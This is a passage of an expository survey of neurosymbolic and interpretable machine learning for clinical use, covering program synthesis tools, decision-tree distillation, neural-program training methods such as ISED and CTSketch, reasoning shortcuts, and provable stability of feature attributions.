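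Another way to save time is to try likely programs first. Lee, Heo and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerating Search-Based Program Synthesis using Learned Probabilistic Models*, give the example of turning "308-916" into "308.916". A search by length wastes time on programs such as "." + ".", which ignores the input and prints two dots. People rarely want that. Lee, Heo, Alur and Naik therefore trained a probabilistic model on solutions to easier problems. Given the unfinished program

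replace(x, "-", ?),

such a model might put the probability of "." in the gap at 0.72 and that of another "-" at 0.001. Each choice gets a length of −log p, as in DiRL's route planning, and a shortest-path search then produces the programs in order of probability.

A model trained this way can overfit its examples. If it has seen hyphens turn into dots, it may give the hyphen a probability of only 0.002 when the task is to turn dots into hyphens, so the search takes longer to reach the right program. The researchers solved this by replacing the characters with labels such as "occurs in the example inputs" and "occurs in the example outputs". The model then learns that people usually replace something from the input with something from the output, which is true in both directions.

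They trained their tool, Euphony, on 762 problems that EUSolver could solve within ten minutes, and tested it on the other 405. With a limit of an hour per problem, Euphony solved 236 and EUSolver solved 87.

Some of those solutions were hardly useful as programs. A synthesiser can fit any consistent list of 1,000 examples with 1,000 conditions, one per example, without finding a general rule. On bit-manipulation problems, EUSolver's solutions averaged 1,097 parts and Euphony's 253, so favouring likely programs also reduced memorisation. Still, one of Euphony's solutions had 2,510 parts for 1,000 examples, and nobody could review a dosing rule that long by reading it.

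### Queries as learned models

Hospitals usually store data in several linked tables, such as one for patients, one for prescriptions and one for blood tests. A *relational query* is a program that selects entries from such tables. It can serve as a classifier by returning the patients it predicts will need attention.

In *Example-Guided Synthesis of Relational Queries*, Thakkar, Naik and colleagues (2021) use the data to guide the search for a query. Their running example has five streets, two of which, Broadway and Whitehall, had a crash. The tables list which streets intersect, which have traffic and which have a green light. Trying queries in order of size would require going through more than 12 million before reaching the right one.

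Their algorithm, EGS, starts instead from a fact about one of the crash streets, such as "Whitehall has a green light". It replaces the name with a variable to get a first query, that a street has a crash if its light is green. This wrongly includes two other streets. Adding the fact that Whitehall has traffic leaves one wrong street. EGS considers only facts that share a name with those it already has, so it next adds that Whitehall crosses Broadway, and then that Broadway has traffic and a green light too. The final query is that a street has a crash if it and another street it crosses both have traffic and a green light. EGS found this in half a second.

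The tables contain finitely many facts, so the search always ends, and if it ends without an answer, no query of the permitted kind fits the examples. In the simplest such case, a points to b, b points to a, and the user wants a query that returns a but not b. No such query exists because a and b are symmetric. The search also fails when two patients have identical records but only one deteriorates. A neural network trained on those records would still produce a prediction for both patients, with no warning that the data cannot distinguish them.

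Thakkar and colleagues tested EGS on 86 tasks. It solved 79, in under a second on average, and proved that the other seven had no solution. The strongest competing tool, ILASP, failed on seven of the 79 even with hints about the form of each answer. In one medical task, EGS took 0.6 seconds to learn a rule for diagnosing bladder inflammation from 640 facts.

Requiring an exact fit is a weakness with real records, because a single wrong diagnosis code can mean that no query fits, or that only a convoluted one does. Thakkar's 2023 thesis, *Example-guided Synthesis of Relational Queries*, extends the approach to noisy data.

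EGS also can't choose a numerical threshold, which most clinical rules need. Decision tree learners are good at choosing thresholds but need the data in a single table. *Relational Query Synthesis ⋈ Decision Tree Learning* (Naik, Thakkar and colleagues, 2023) combines the two in a tool called Libra. An EGS-style search picks tables to join, and a tree learner picks the tests on the joined table. An ordinary tree learner needs a label on every row, but in the paper's example the user labels students, and a student has one row for each course taken. Alice belongs in the answer because one of her three courses is an engineering course numbered below 500. Only that row has to pass the tests, while every row of an excluded student has to fail. Naik and colleagues changed the score the learner uses to choose tests to account for this. Medical data often has the same structure, with one outcome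 per patient and dozens of blood tests.

Libra solved 1,361 of 1,475 tasks, in 59 seconds on average. Two other tools solved 673 and 195, although the researchers gave them the constants used in the intended queries. A query can fit the examples without being the one the user intended. In one task, the user wanted the 1996 fee at San Francisco State University, which is campus 18 in the database. Libra's query looked up the fee for campus 18 without specifying the year. It gave the right answer because the database held only the 1996 fee for that campus, but if the 1997 fee were added, it would return both. In 271 of the solved tasks, Libra's query was smaller than the intended one, which Naik and colleagues attribute to examples that did not fully specify the task.

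Libra is also limited by database size. The largest database it handled had 5,303 rows, and most of its failures involved databases with more than 5,000. One long stay in intensive care can generate that many measurements.

Synthesis can also produce classifiers for data that arrives as a stream. In *Network Traffic Classification by Program Synthesis* (2021), Shi, Li, Loo and Alur describe Sharingan, which takes recordings of normal and malicious network traffic and searches for a program that tells them apart. The programs are written in NetQRE, a language for computing quantities over a sequence of packets. A program might count the connections a computer opens but never completes, and report an attack if the count passes a threshold. Sharingan takes minutes on large tasks, and its accuracy is comparable to that of other learned intrusion detectors. A network engineer can read the program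 and change the threshold by hand.

### Turning a trained network into a tree

These methods learn from labelled examples, but a controller needs a good action in every state it reaches, and nobody has a list of those actions. A trained neural policy can supply them, and a simpler model can then be trained to imitate the network, which is called *distillation*. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) used distillation in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* to produce decision trees small enough to verify.

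VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. It first runs the network, records its action in each state and fits a tree to the record. This tree makes small mistakes, which lead to states the network never visited and for which the tree has no examples. VIPER therefore also runs the tree, records what the network would have done in each state the tree reached, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. It repeats this many times and keeps the best tree.

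A small tree can't copy every decision, so VIPER concentrates on the ones that matter. It gives each state s the weight

V(s) − min<sub>a</sub> Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward after action a, and V(s) is the estimate when the network follows its own choice. As an invented example, take an insulin policy. At a glucose level of 120 mg/dL, the best dose might be worth 50 points and the worst 48, so the weight is 2. At 70 mg/dL, the best action might be worth 40 and the worst −60, which gives a weight of 100. The tree will then spend its few branches on getting the second decision right.

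Trees are easier to verify than neural networks because each path from the root to a leaf is a list of comparisons, and all states that satisfy them get the same action. For a tree with 30 leaves, a verifier has to check only 30 cases per step, far fewer than the combinations of on and off units in even a small network. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree that provably never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong, and another that provably keeps a pole balanced on a cart. For a version of the Atari game Pong, they proved that the tree's choices were robust to small changes in the input. All three trees scored as well as the networks they imitated. The proofs apply only to the trees, so a user who wants the guarantee has to run the tree instead of the network.

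In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) train small networks to answer questions about family trees and graphs, such as whether a person has a father. They keep the network, and use software to extract a logical formula from its weights and prove that the two agree on every possible input. For the father question, one network's output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father in the data, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one. The sign of the output is therefore always correct, in families of any size, although training used at most 40 people at a time.

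In separate trials on two graph tasks, Hara and Watanabe also fed counterexamples from the checker back into training, much as in the synthesis loop, and this increased the number of networks they could prove correct. In the main experiment, 74 of 100 attempts on the primary tasks ended in a proof. Testing alone would have suggested more success. Six of the ten networks trained to determine whether one person is another's sister made no errors on held-out data, but only one was proved correct. The checker also compared each network with a correct formula supplied from the start. No such formula would be available for a clinical rule that nobody has written down yet.

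### Images, signals and tables

The main objection to small programs is that they can't match networks on images and raw signals. In every success above, each input already had a clear meaning, such as a heart rate, a green light or a course number. VIPER's Atari policy received the positions of the ball and paddle, not the pixels on the screen. A ten-second electrocardiogram with 12 leads and 500 readings per second is a list of 60,000 numbers. A test such as "reading 4,210 is above 0.3" is useless, because the same heartbeat could arrive a tenth of a second later. A program could first compute heart rate or the width of each beat, but then an engineer has to know in advance which quantities matter. Networks are good at finding those quantities, so neurosymbolic programs leave that part to a network.

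The usual reply is that much medical data comes in tables whose columns already have a meaning, and that doctors already use small programs on it. CURB-65, a score for the severity of pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, high urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. A score of three or more indicates severe disease. A synthesiser could easily find a rule like this if its grammar included addition. With only "and" and "or", it would have to list all ten ways of choosing three criteria from five, and a search that prefers short programs might choose a simpler but worse rule.

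The reply is reasonable, but these studies don't provide enough evidence for it. Tree-based methods have a strong record on tabular data, but the most accurate ones usually add up the outputs of hundreds of trees, and the result is no easier to read than a network. Apart from the bladder diagnosis, the tests of EGS and Libra involved puzzles, code analysis and general-purpose databases, so they don't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by replacing a network with a rule that fits on one page.

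## Programs that call neural networks

In a neurosymbolic program, neural networks turn the raw input into *symbols*, such as digits, words or yes-or-no findings, and an ordinary program computes the answer from them. Suppose a hospital wants to calculate CURB-65, a pneumonia severity score, from handwritten charts. A network could read the breathing rate, blood pressure and other entries, and a few lines of code could add up the points. The code is short enough to inspect and verify, and the network handles the handwriting because good rules for reading it are hard to write.

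### Learning symbols from final answers

Training the network is straightforward if someone has labelled every handwritten entry, but such labels are expensive. The hospital is more likely to have only a final score for each chart, so the network has to learn to read the entries with those scores as its only training labels.

Networks learn by *gradient descent*, in which software calculates how a tiny change to each weight would change the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. An ordinary program blocks this calculation. CURB-65 gives a point for 30 or more breaths a minute, so the score has no slope for gradient descent to follow. It stays the same when the rate changes from 22 to 23 and jumps when the rate changes from 29 to 30.

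Probabilities restore the slope. Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs*, give an example with two images, each showing a 0, 1 or 2. The label is the sum, 3. The network gives these probabilities:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Second image | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Two combinations add up to 3, so the probability of the right answer is

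0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45.

This number changes smoothly with the network's probabilities. Raising the probability that the first digit is 1 increases it at a rate of 0.7, while raising the probability that the digit is 2 increases it at a rate of 0.1. Training therefore pushes the network's prediction for the first image mainly towards 1, the correct digit, even though the image has no label.

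DeepProbLog and Scallop, two logic programming languages, do this calculation automatically. But the program has to be written in one of them, which rules out calls to a language model and most existing software.

### ISED: running the program on samples

Solko-Breslin, Alur, Naik, Wong and their co-authors removed that restriction with an algorithm called ISED, for "infer, sample, estimate, descend". It runs the program without looking inside it.

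In the *infer* step, the network produces the probabilities in the table. In the *sample* step, ISED draws pairs of digits according to those probabilities and runs the program on each. If it draws (1, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 1), the program returns 3, 1 and 3. In the *estimate* step, ISED scores each answer by adding up the probabilities of the sampled pairs that produced it. The answer 3 gets 0.45, as before, the answer 1 gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and answers that no sampled pair produced get zero. ISED rescales these scores and compares them with a target of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. In the *descend* step, gradient descent changes the network's weights to raise the score for 3 and lower the score for 1. The gradient passes through sums and products of probabilities, not through the program.

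REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, also needs only to run the program. It rewards each symbol that appeared in a successful sample but doesn't record which symbols appeared together. In the example, it would produce the same signal if the successful pairs had been (1, 1) and (2, 2). ISED keeps track of the combinations and also learns from samples that gave a wrong answer.

The researchers tested ISED on 16 tasks. Eleven involved adding, comparing or counting handwritten digits, and the others were handwritten formulas, sudoku puzzles, two versions of a leaf identification task, and recognising types of room. The sampling methods normally ran the program 100 times per training example. On eight tasks, ISED was more accurate than all four of the other methods that treat the program as a black box. It also beat DeepProbLog and Scallop on nine of the 14 tasks that can be written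 as logic programs. On formulas of up to seven symbols, it got 97.3 percent of the results right and Scallop got 96.7 percent. It was less reliable on some easier tasks. Its accuracy at adding two digits averaged only 80 percent and varied widely between runs, although it reached 94 percent when adding four.

Two of the tasks used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, as part of the program. In one, a network described the edge, shape and texture of a leaf, and the program used GPT-4 to match the description to one of 11 species. In the other, networks listed the objects in a photograph, and GPT-4 picked the most likely of nine types of room.

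| Method | Leaves | Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| ISED with GPT-4 | 80.0% | 68.6% |
| A-NeSI with GPT-4 | 72.4% | 61.5% |
| A network alone | 76.1% | 37.2% |
| CLIP, with no extra training | 20.2% | 51.1% |

A-NeSI trains an extra network to imitate the program and uses that network's gradient. CLIP is a general model that matches images to text. The gain on rooms is large, probably because 830 training photographs are too few for a network to learn what makes a room an office, while GPT-4 can already identify an office from its contents. On leaves, ISED's lead over the plain network is about four of the 110 test images. A hand-written decision tree used in place of GPT-4 did at least as well, with 82.3 percent, and a botanist can check the tree.

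ISED's main weakness is that its accuracy falls as the number of symbols grows. On sums of 12 digits, with 120 samples per example, it still got 86 percent right, while the closest competing methods got less than 8 percent. On sums of 16 digits, it got only 8 percent right even with 1,600 samples, while a competing method with a better sampling strategy got 84 percent.

### CTSketch: shrinking the table

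A complete summary of a program is a table with one entry for every combination of symbols. The table has 10,000 entries for four digits and 10<sup>16</sup> for 16 digits, which is too many to list, and even a large sample covers almost none of them. *CTSketch* (Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, including Alur and Wong, 2025) makes the table smaller in two ways.

The first approach is to split the program into parts. To add four digits, a program can add them in pairs and then add the two results. Each pair needs a 10 × 10 table. Each result ranges from 0 to 18, so the last step needs a 19 × 19 table. The three tables have 561 entries in total, instead of 10,000. Adding 1,024 digits takes ten layers of pairwise additions, and the last layer needs the largest table, which is 4,609 × 4,609.

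That table still has 21 million entries, so CTSketch also compresses, or *sketches*, each one. A table with any number of dimensions is called a *tensor*, and the method approximates it by a product of much smaller tensors. For addition this works extremely well, because

a + b = a × 1 + 1 × b.

Every entry is the sum of two products, and each product multiplies a number that depends only on the row by a number that depends only on the column. Two numbers per row and two per column, 18,436 in all, are therefore enough to reproduce the whole table.

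During training, CTSketch multiplies the network's probabilities by these small tensors to get the expected result. For the two images above, the expected digits are 1.2 and 1.5, so the expected sum is 2.7. CTSketch turns this into probabilities that peak around 2.7, with 3 the most likely value, and passes them to the next layer. After training, it discards the sketches and runs the original program on the most probable symbol for each image. The final program therefore adds correctly even if an inaccurate sketch has harmed the network's training.

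Choi and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a sketch can distort the probabilities of a part's answers, but only for a slower version of the method that rebuilds the full table.

They trained each system on 5,000 sums with only the totals as labels:

| Digits in the sum | CTSketch | Best other method | Reader with 99% accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.2% | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 16 | 83.8% | 83.0% | 85.2% |
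| 64 | 47.1% | 44.4% | 52.6% |
| 256 | 7.8% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| 1,024 | 2.7% | 1.2% | 0.003% |

The last column gives the chance of reading every digit correctly. On the largest task, with 1,024 digits, the trained network rarely got the exact total, but it read 93.7 percent of individual digits correctly, which is remarkable given that its only feedback was one total per thousand images. At that accuracy, it misread about 65 digits in a typical sum, so nearly all of its exactly correct totals came from errors that cancelled out.

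Other programs are harder to compress than addition. The table for seven-symbol formulas has 14<sup>7</sup> entries, about 105 million. With a moderately detailed sketch, the network reached 95 percent accuracy in 70 minutes, while training with the full table reached only about 80 percent after 90 minutes. With the crudest sketch the researchers tried, the network did not learn properly.

The larger obstacle is that a person has to split the program by hand, which may be difficult or impossible for complex tasks. Choi and colleagues suggest that program synthesis might eventually do this. Their Penn colleagues Stein, Naik and others (2025) are blunter about the whole field, writing in *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* that problems with training and scaling limit these methods to "simplistic problems". Results on adding handwritten digits are little evidence against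 this claim.

### Using models that are already trained

One response is to skip the training and use a *foundation model*, a large network such as GPT-4 or CLIP that has already learned from enormous amounts of data. *Relational Programming with Foundation Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents Vieira, an extension of Scallop that treats such a model as a function from one database table to another. For example, a program can take a table of mountains, call GPT to fill in a column of heights, and query the result like any other table. When a model returns probabilities, Vieira carries them through the program's reasoning.

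In one of the nine test tasks, the input is a story about a family, and the question is how two characters are related. GPT-4 extracts the relationships the story mentions, and rules such as "a mother's mother is a grandmother" supply the rest. Li and colleagues connected 12 models in this way and report accuracy comparable to or better than competing methods. A reader can check the family rules, but a relationship that GPT-4 misreads or invents enters the reasoning as a fact.

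### Right answers from wrong symbols

The same limit applies to any proof about a neurosymbolic program, because provably correct code can still produce wrong output if the network gives it wrong symbols. Small error rates also add up. If a network reads each of CURB-65's five findings correctly 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right for only about 90 percent of patients.

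Errors like these at least show up in tests, because some of the final answers are wrong. A more awkward failure leaves every final answer right. Suppose a network reads two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the program computes their *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Now suppose the network has learned the two digits the wrong way round:

| True bits | Correct label | Bits the network reports | Program's answer |
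|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The network misreads every symbol, but the program still gives the right answer every time. The four rows cover all possible inputs, so more data of the same kind can't reveal the mistake, and training doesn't favor the correct network. The mistake causes harm when someone reuses the network in, for example, a program that checks whether both bits are 1, which would answer "yes" for two zeros.

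Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a *reasoning shortcut*. Their main example is a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A car whose network confuses the two still stops correctly every time. If engineers then put the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance drives at pedestrians. Shortcuts also undermine verification, because a proof that the car always stops for a pedestrian shows only that it stops whenever the network's "pedestrian" symbol is on.

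CURB-65 has the same weakness. Each finding adds one point, so a network trained only on total scores could swap "confused" and "low blood pressure" on every chart and still get every total right. A doctor who read the list of findings would see the wrong ones.

One of ISED's benchmark tasks was to decide whether two digits are equal, and ISED scored 96 percent. Any consistent renaming of the ten digits gives the right answer, so 10!, or 3,628,800, ways of reading them fit the labels perfectly. The score is therefore not evidence that the network identifies 3s as 3 and 8s as 8. Addition restricts the possible readings much more. If the training data include two 4s with the label 8, a network that reads each image separately has to read each of them as 4.

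Whether a shortcut exists therefore depends on the program and on how the network receives its input. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) shows this for the exclusive-or of three bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If the network reads each bit's image separately, swapping 0 and 1 turns three zeros into three ones and gives the wrong answer, so the labels rule the swap out. If the network reads all three images together, it can output any triple with the right exclusive-or. Each label has four such triples, so there are 4<sup>4</sup> × 4<sup>4</sup> = 65,536 ways to assign them to the eight inputs. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) reports that DeepProbLog learned shortcuts on the three-bit task.

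The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. In the two-bit example, one image labelled "0" is enough to rule out the swap. Training the network on a second task can also work. If the network must answer "are both bits 1?" as well as exclusive-or, the swapped network fails on two zeros. Another method, *reconstruction*, requires software to rebuild the image from the symbols. This discourages a network from giving different things the same symbol, but it doesn't help with a swap, because the swapped symbols contain as much information as the correct ones.

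*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares inputs with a few labelled prototypes. With very few labels, this substantially improved the symbols that networks learned, in artificial tasks and in one with real driving images. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the program's rules, which designers can look for before training. Checking for simple swaps is not enough, because some shortcuts are longer cycles, such as reading 1 as 2, 2 as 3 and 3 as 1. Marconato and colleagues conclude that no known remedy is effective without a lot of labelling.

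### Explaining a prediction in words

Two medical systems built by other groups in 2026 combine rules with language models in very different proportions. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) predicts which intensive care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital, and generates a written explanation of each prediction. The researchers used 9,294 intensive care stays for training and 3,951 for validation, all from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital.

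The basic models used 18 measurements, such as age, blood pressure and urine output. NEURON adds information from SNOMED CT, a standard hierarchy of medical terms in which, for example, one disease is a kind of another. Software condenses each patient's place in this hierarchy into 32 numbers and counts how many of the patient's codes fall into each broad category. A model's AUC is the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Adding this information raised the AUC of the four types of model tested from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77. But at its standard threshold, the model with the highest AUC flagged 18 percent of the patients who died, compared with 20 percent without the hierarchy.

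For the explanation, a method called SHAP first scores how much each input raised or lowered the predicted risk. Fixed code lists the most important inputs and compares the measurements with published danger thresholds. A language model then combines these lists with the patient's notes and medical background into a short narrative.

A second language model graded the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 30 repetitions, the narratives averaged 0.81 and a plain-text version of the SHAP output averaged 0.56. Most of the difference came from the narratives' higher scores for being useful and easy to understand. Scores for faithfulness to the prediction model's actual inputs were almost equal, at 0.76 for the narratives and 0.75 for the plain-text version. All of these scores are a language model's judgments, and clinicians have not yet evaluated the narratives.

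No logical check covers the finished narrative. Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave the language model strict written rules, but it still added claims that its sources didn't support. A smaller model sometimes wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when the record showed neither. *Logicbreaks* (2025) shows that a language model can be made to break the rules it is given.

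### Scoring sepsis treatment against the guidelines

In *How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?*, Tripathi, Roy and colleagues (2026) give the language model a much smaller role. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and international guidelines set out what doctors should do in the first hours. The system reviews 2,438 past episodes in MIMIC-IV and scores how closely the treatment followed eight rules, such as giving antibiotics within an hour. It does not predict sepsis.

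The records contain 1,691 different drug names, including brand names such as "Zosyn" (piperacillin-tazobactam). MedGemma, a medical language model, sorts each name into a category such as "antibiotic", and a set of hand-written text patterns does the same separately. The two methods gave the same category for 94 percent of drug names but only 61 percent of laboratory entries. To settle the 97 drug names on which they differed, the researchers compared each name with typical examples of the categories, using MedGemma's internal representations, so the check is not fully independent. The choice of method made little difference, however, since scores based on the patterns alone and on MedGemma alone differed in only 80 episodes.

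From there on, everything is a fixed formula. Antibiotics within 60 minutes score 1, and after that the score declines gradually with the time t in minutes:

score = e<sup>−(t − 60)² / (2 × 30²)</sup>.

This gives 0.61 at 90 minutes and about 0.13 at 120. The overall result is a weighted average. The antibiotic rule has a weight of 0.9. Measuring lactate, a sign of poor blood supply to the tissues, has a weight of 1, and taking blood cultures before the antibiotics has a weight of 0.5. If only these three rules apply, and a patient gets antibiotics at 90 minutes and everything else on time, the result is

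(0.9 × 0.61 + 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) / 2.4 = 0.85.

An explicit formula makes it possible to check general claims about the score. For example, giving antibiotics sooner can lower it. If the lactate test is on time and a nurse takes the cultures at 40 minutes, antibiotics at 45 minutes earn a perfect score, but antibiotics at 30 minutes break the rule about cultures and earn only 0.79. Doctors can then decide whether they want to reward that delay. If a neural network computed the score, they might never find out that it rewarded the delay.

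The average score over all episodes was 37 percent, and only 13 percent of episodes met the one-hour limit for antibiotics. Both figures probably make the care look worse than it was. The formula gives zero when a required time is missing from the record, and the antibiotic time was missing in 32 percent of episodes. According to the clinicians who advised the project, many patients also receive antibiotics before they reach intensive care, and the system penalises that.

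Tripathi and colleagues call failures in the first hour "the primary driver" of long stays in intensive care, but across 2,362 episodes the correlation between treatment score and length of stay was only −0.026. That accounts for less than 0.1 percent of the variation and could easily be chance. Patients whose treatment scored high did have shorter stays, at 3.8 days compared with 5.1 for those with low scores. The study didn't look at whether patients survived.

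## Explanations with a provable stability radius

SHAP, the method NEURON uses to score how much each measurement affected a patient's predicted risk, can also score every part of an image. Software then highlights the parts with the highest scores. The highlighted image is a *feature attribution*, an explanation that marks which parts of an input mattered to a prediction.

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, give the example of a network that detects pneumonia in a chest X-ray. They kept the quarter of the image with the highest SHAP scores and hid the rest. When they revealed one more 28-by-28-pixel patch, one sixty-fourth of the image, the network's confidence in pneumonia changed sharply. The highlighted quarter evidently left out something that mattered, although a doctor would naturally take it as the evidence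 for the diagnosis.

### Adding patches back

The image is 224 pixels square, so it divides into 64 such patches. An explanation is then a *mask*, a list of 64 ones and zeros that marks each patch as important or not. To test an explanation, software blanks out the unmarked patches and runs the classifier on what remains. Xue and colleagues define four properties:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
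| Consistency | The marked patches alone give the same prediction as the full image |
| Stability | The prediction from the marked patches stays the same whichever other patches are revealed |
| Incremental stability with radius r | It stays the same when up to r other patches are revealed |
| Decremental stability with radius r | It also holds for the full image with up to r unmarked patches hidden |

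These properties concern a single image, so they differ from the stability of a patient's risk score from hour to hour. They also differ from local robustness, where the input changes are slight shifts in brightness rather than whole patches appearing or disappearing.

An explanation that marks the entire image is always stable, because there is nothing left to reveal. A useful explanation also has to be small, which makes full stability hard to check. If it marks k of n patches, the other n − k can each be hidden or visible, which gives 2<sup>n−k</sup> images to test. With 16 of 64 patches marked, that is 2<sup>48</sup>, or about 280 trillion images, which would take almost 9,000 years to classify at a thousand images a second.

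The incremental and decremental versions cover the two ends of this range. With 48 unmarked patches, a radius of 24 for both would prove full stability, because any selection either adds at most 24 patches to the explanation or omits at most 24 from the full image. In practice, the provable radii are much smaller.

### Multiplicative smoothing

A small Lipschitz constant would give such a proof, but ordinary image classifiers have no useful bound on how much revealing one patch can change a prediction. Xue and colleagues therefore build a classifier that has a useful bound.

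Their method, *multiplicative smoothing*, runs the original classifier on many copies of the image. In each copy, every patch stays visible with probability λ and is otherwise blank. The new classifier outputs the average of the predictions.

This average is λ-Lipschitz in the mask, meaning that revealing or hiding one patch changes each class's probability by at most λ. If two masks differ only in patch 20, the smoothing blanks out that patch in a fraction 1 − λ of the copies, so the original classifier receives identical images and gives identical predictions. In the remaining fraction λ, each predicted probability can change by at most 1, so the average can change by at most λ. If the masks differ in d patches, the limit is dλ. The argument doesn't depend on the original classifier, so it works for a network of any size.

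Each revealed patch can therefore lower the top class's probability by at most λ and raise the runner-up's by at most λ. The gap between them shrinks by at most 2λ per patch, which gives the radius:

r = (top probability − runner-up probability) / 2λ

Suppose λ = 1/8 and the smoothed classifier, given only the marked patches, assigns 0.8 to pneumonia and 0.2 to "healthy". The gap is 0.6 and the radius is 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4, so adding up to two more patches out of the 48 can't change the prediction. The same formula applied to the full image gives the decremental radius. The gap can't exceed 1, so with λ = 1/8 the radius can't exceed 4. For λ above 1/2, the radius is always less than one patch, so it guarantees nothing.

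Smoothing is an established technique for proving robustness, but the usual version adds random noise, which doesn't work for masks. A hidden patch has a mask value of 0. If noise raises this to 0.3, the patch appears at 30 percent of its brightness, and the classifier sees part of the image that the explanation left out. A bound proved for these partly hidden patches doesn't apply to an image whose patches are fully hidden. Multiplying the mask by noise avoids this problem because a value of 0 stays 0.

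The average is also hard to compute exactly. If an independent coin flip determines whether each patch stays visible, there are 2<sup>64</sup> possible copies. A random sample of them would give only an estimate, and the guarantee would become probabilistic. But the proof requires only that each patch, taken by itself, is visible in a fraction λ of the copies, so the patches don't have to be chosen independently.

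Xue and colleagues therefore coordinate which patches are visible. They assign each patch a random position in advance on a dial with 64 positions. A window covers eight neighbouring positions, and the patches inside it are visible. As the dial turns through all 64 steps, each patch is visible for exactly eight, the required 1/8. The 64 resulting copies give the exact average, so one prediction takes 64 runs of the original classifier. Using as few as 16 steps also worked well. An unlucky arrangement of patches could make the copies unrepresentative, although this did not happen in the experiments. It would affect the quality of the predictions, but the proof would still hold.

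### What the certificates cost

Xue and colleagues tested their guarantees on everyday photographs and tweets, not X-rays. Two image classifiers, Vision Transformer and ResNet50, each labelled 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. A language model, RoBERTa, classified the sentiment of tweets, with each word or word fragment as a feature. Before the tests, the researchers trained all three models further on inputs with random parts missing, so that they would perform better under smoothing.

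The provable radii were small. With λ = 1/8 and the top quarter of SHAP scores as the explanation, about 20 percent of the photographs had a consistent explanation with an incremental radius of at least 1 percent of the image, according to the team's blog, DebugML. One patch is about 1.6 percent of the image, so even fewer photographs may have a guarantee that covers a single patch. Decremental radii were larger, because the classifier receives most of the picture and is more confident.

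The true radii are probably much larger than the provable ones. The researchers ran an attack on 250 photographs, searching for additions that would change the prediction. The explanations often withstood additions of up to 32 patches, or half the image, while the largest provable radius was four patches. The attack may have missed some additions that would change the prediction, so this result does not prove the larger radii.

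Accuracy falls as λ does, because the classifier works from emptier images. ResNet50 suffered most. The two others are transformers and were more resilient. An early draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, a 2025 follow-up from the same group, gives figures for off-the-shelf versions of both transformers:

| λ | Largest possible radius | Vision Transformer, photographs | RoBERTa, emotions in tweets |
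|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | none | 89.3% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 66.3% | 39.8% |

The emotion task has four possible answers, so 39.8 percent is not far above guessing. The extra training in 2023 probably reduced these losses. Obtaining the certificates still lowers accuracy, as training for provable robustness does, and the certificates apply only to the smoothed classifier, not the more accurate original.

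For radii this small, brute force is a serious alternative to smoothing. There are 213,052 ways to reveal between one and four of 48 hidden patches, and a computer processing a thousand images a second could test all of them on the original classifier in under four minutes, with no loss of accuracy. Smoothing needs only 64 runs, so it suits a system that has to certify thousands of explanations quickly. Its speed advantage also grows with finer patches. With 196 patches, 49 of them marked, the exhaustive test would need about 19 million runs and take over five hours.

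### Counting how often a prediction survives

In the final version of the follow-up paper, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) replace the worst case with an average. Their *stability rate* is the probability that revealing a random selection of up to r more patches leaves the prediction unchanged. They call this *soft stability*, and the all-or-nothing version *hard stability*.

Estimating the rate requires no smoothing. The software draws N random selections, runs the original classifier on each and counts how often the prediction stays the same. To be within ε of the true rate with confidence 1 − δ, it needs

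N ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε².

A sample of 150 runs is enough to keep the error to at most 10 percentage points with 90 percent confidence, regardless of the classifier or the number of patches. Keeping the error to one point with 99 percent confidence takes about 26,500 runs.

The rate can distinguish explanations that look alike. In one example on DebugML, SHAP and another method, LIME, mark largely the same parts of a photograph. When up to two more patches are revealed, the prediction stays the same 76 percent of the time with SHAP's explanation and 37 percent with LIME's. Jin and colleagues tested five ways of choosing the marked features, including a random one, on 2,000 photographs and 10,653 tweets. SHAP and LIME gave the most stable explanations for photographs, but the differences between methods were less clear on tweets. The guarantees remained informative for far larger additions than multiplicative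 smoothing could certify.

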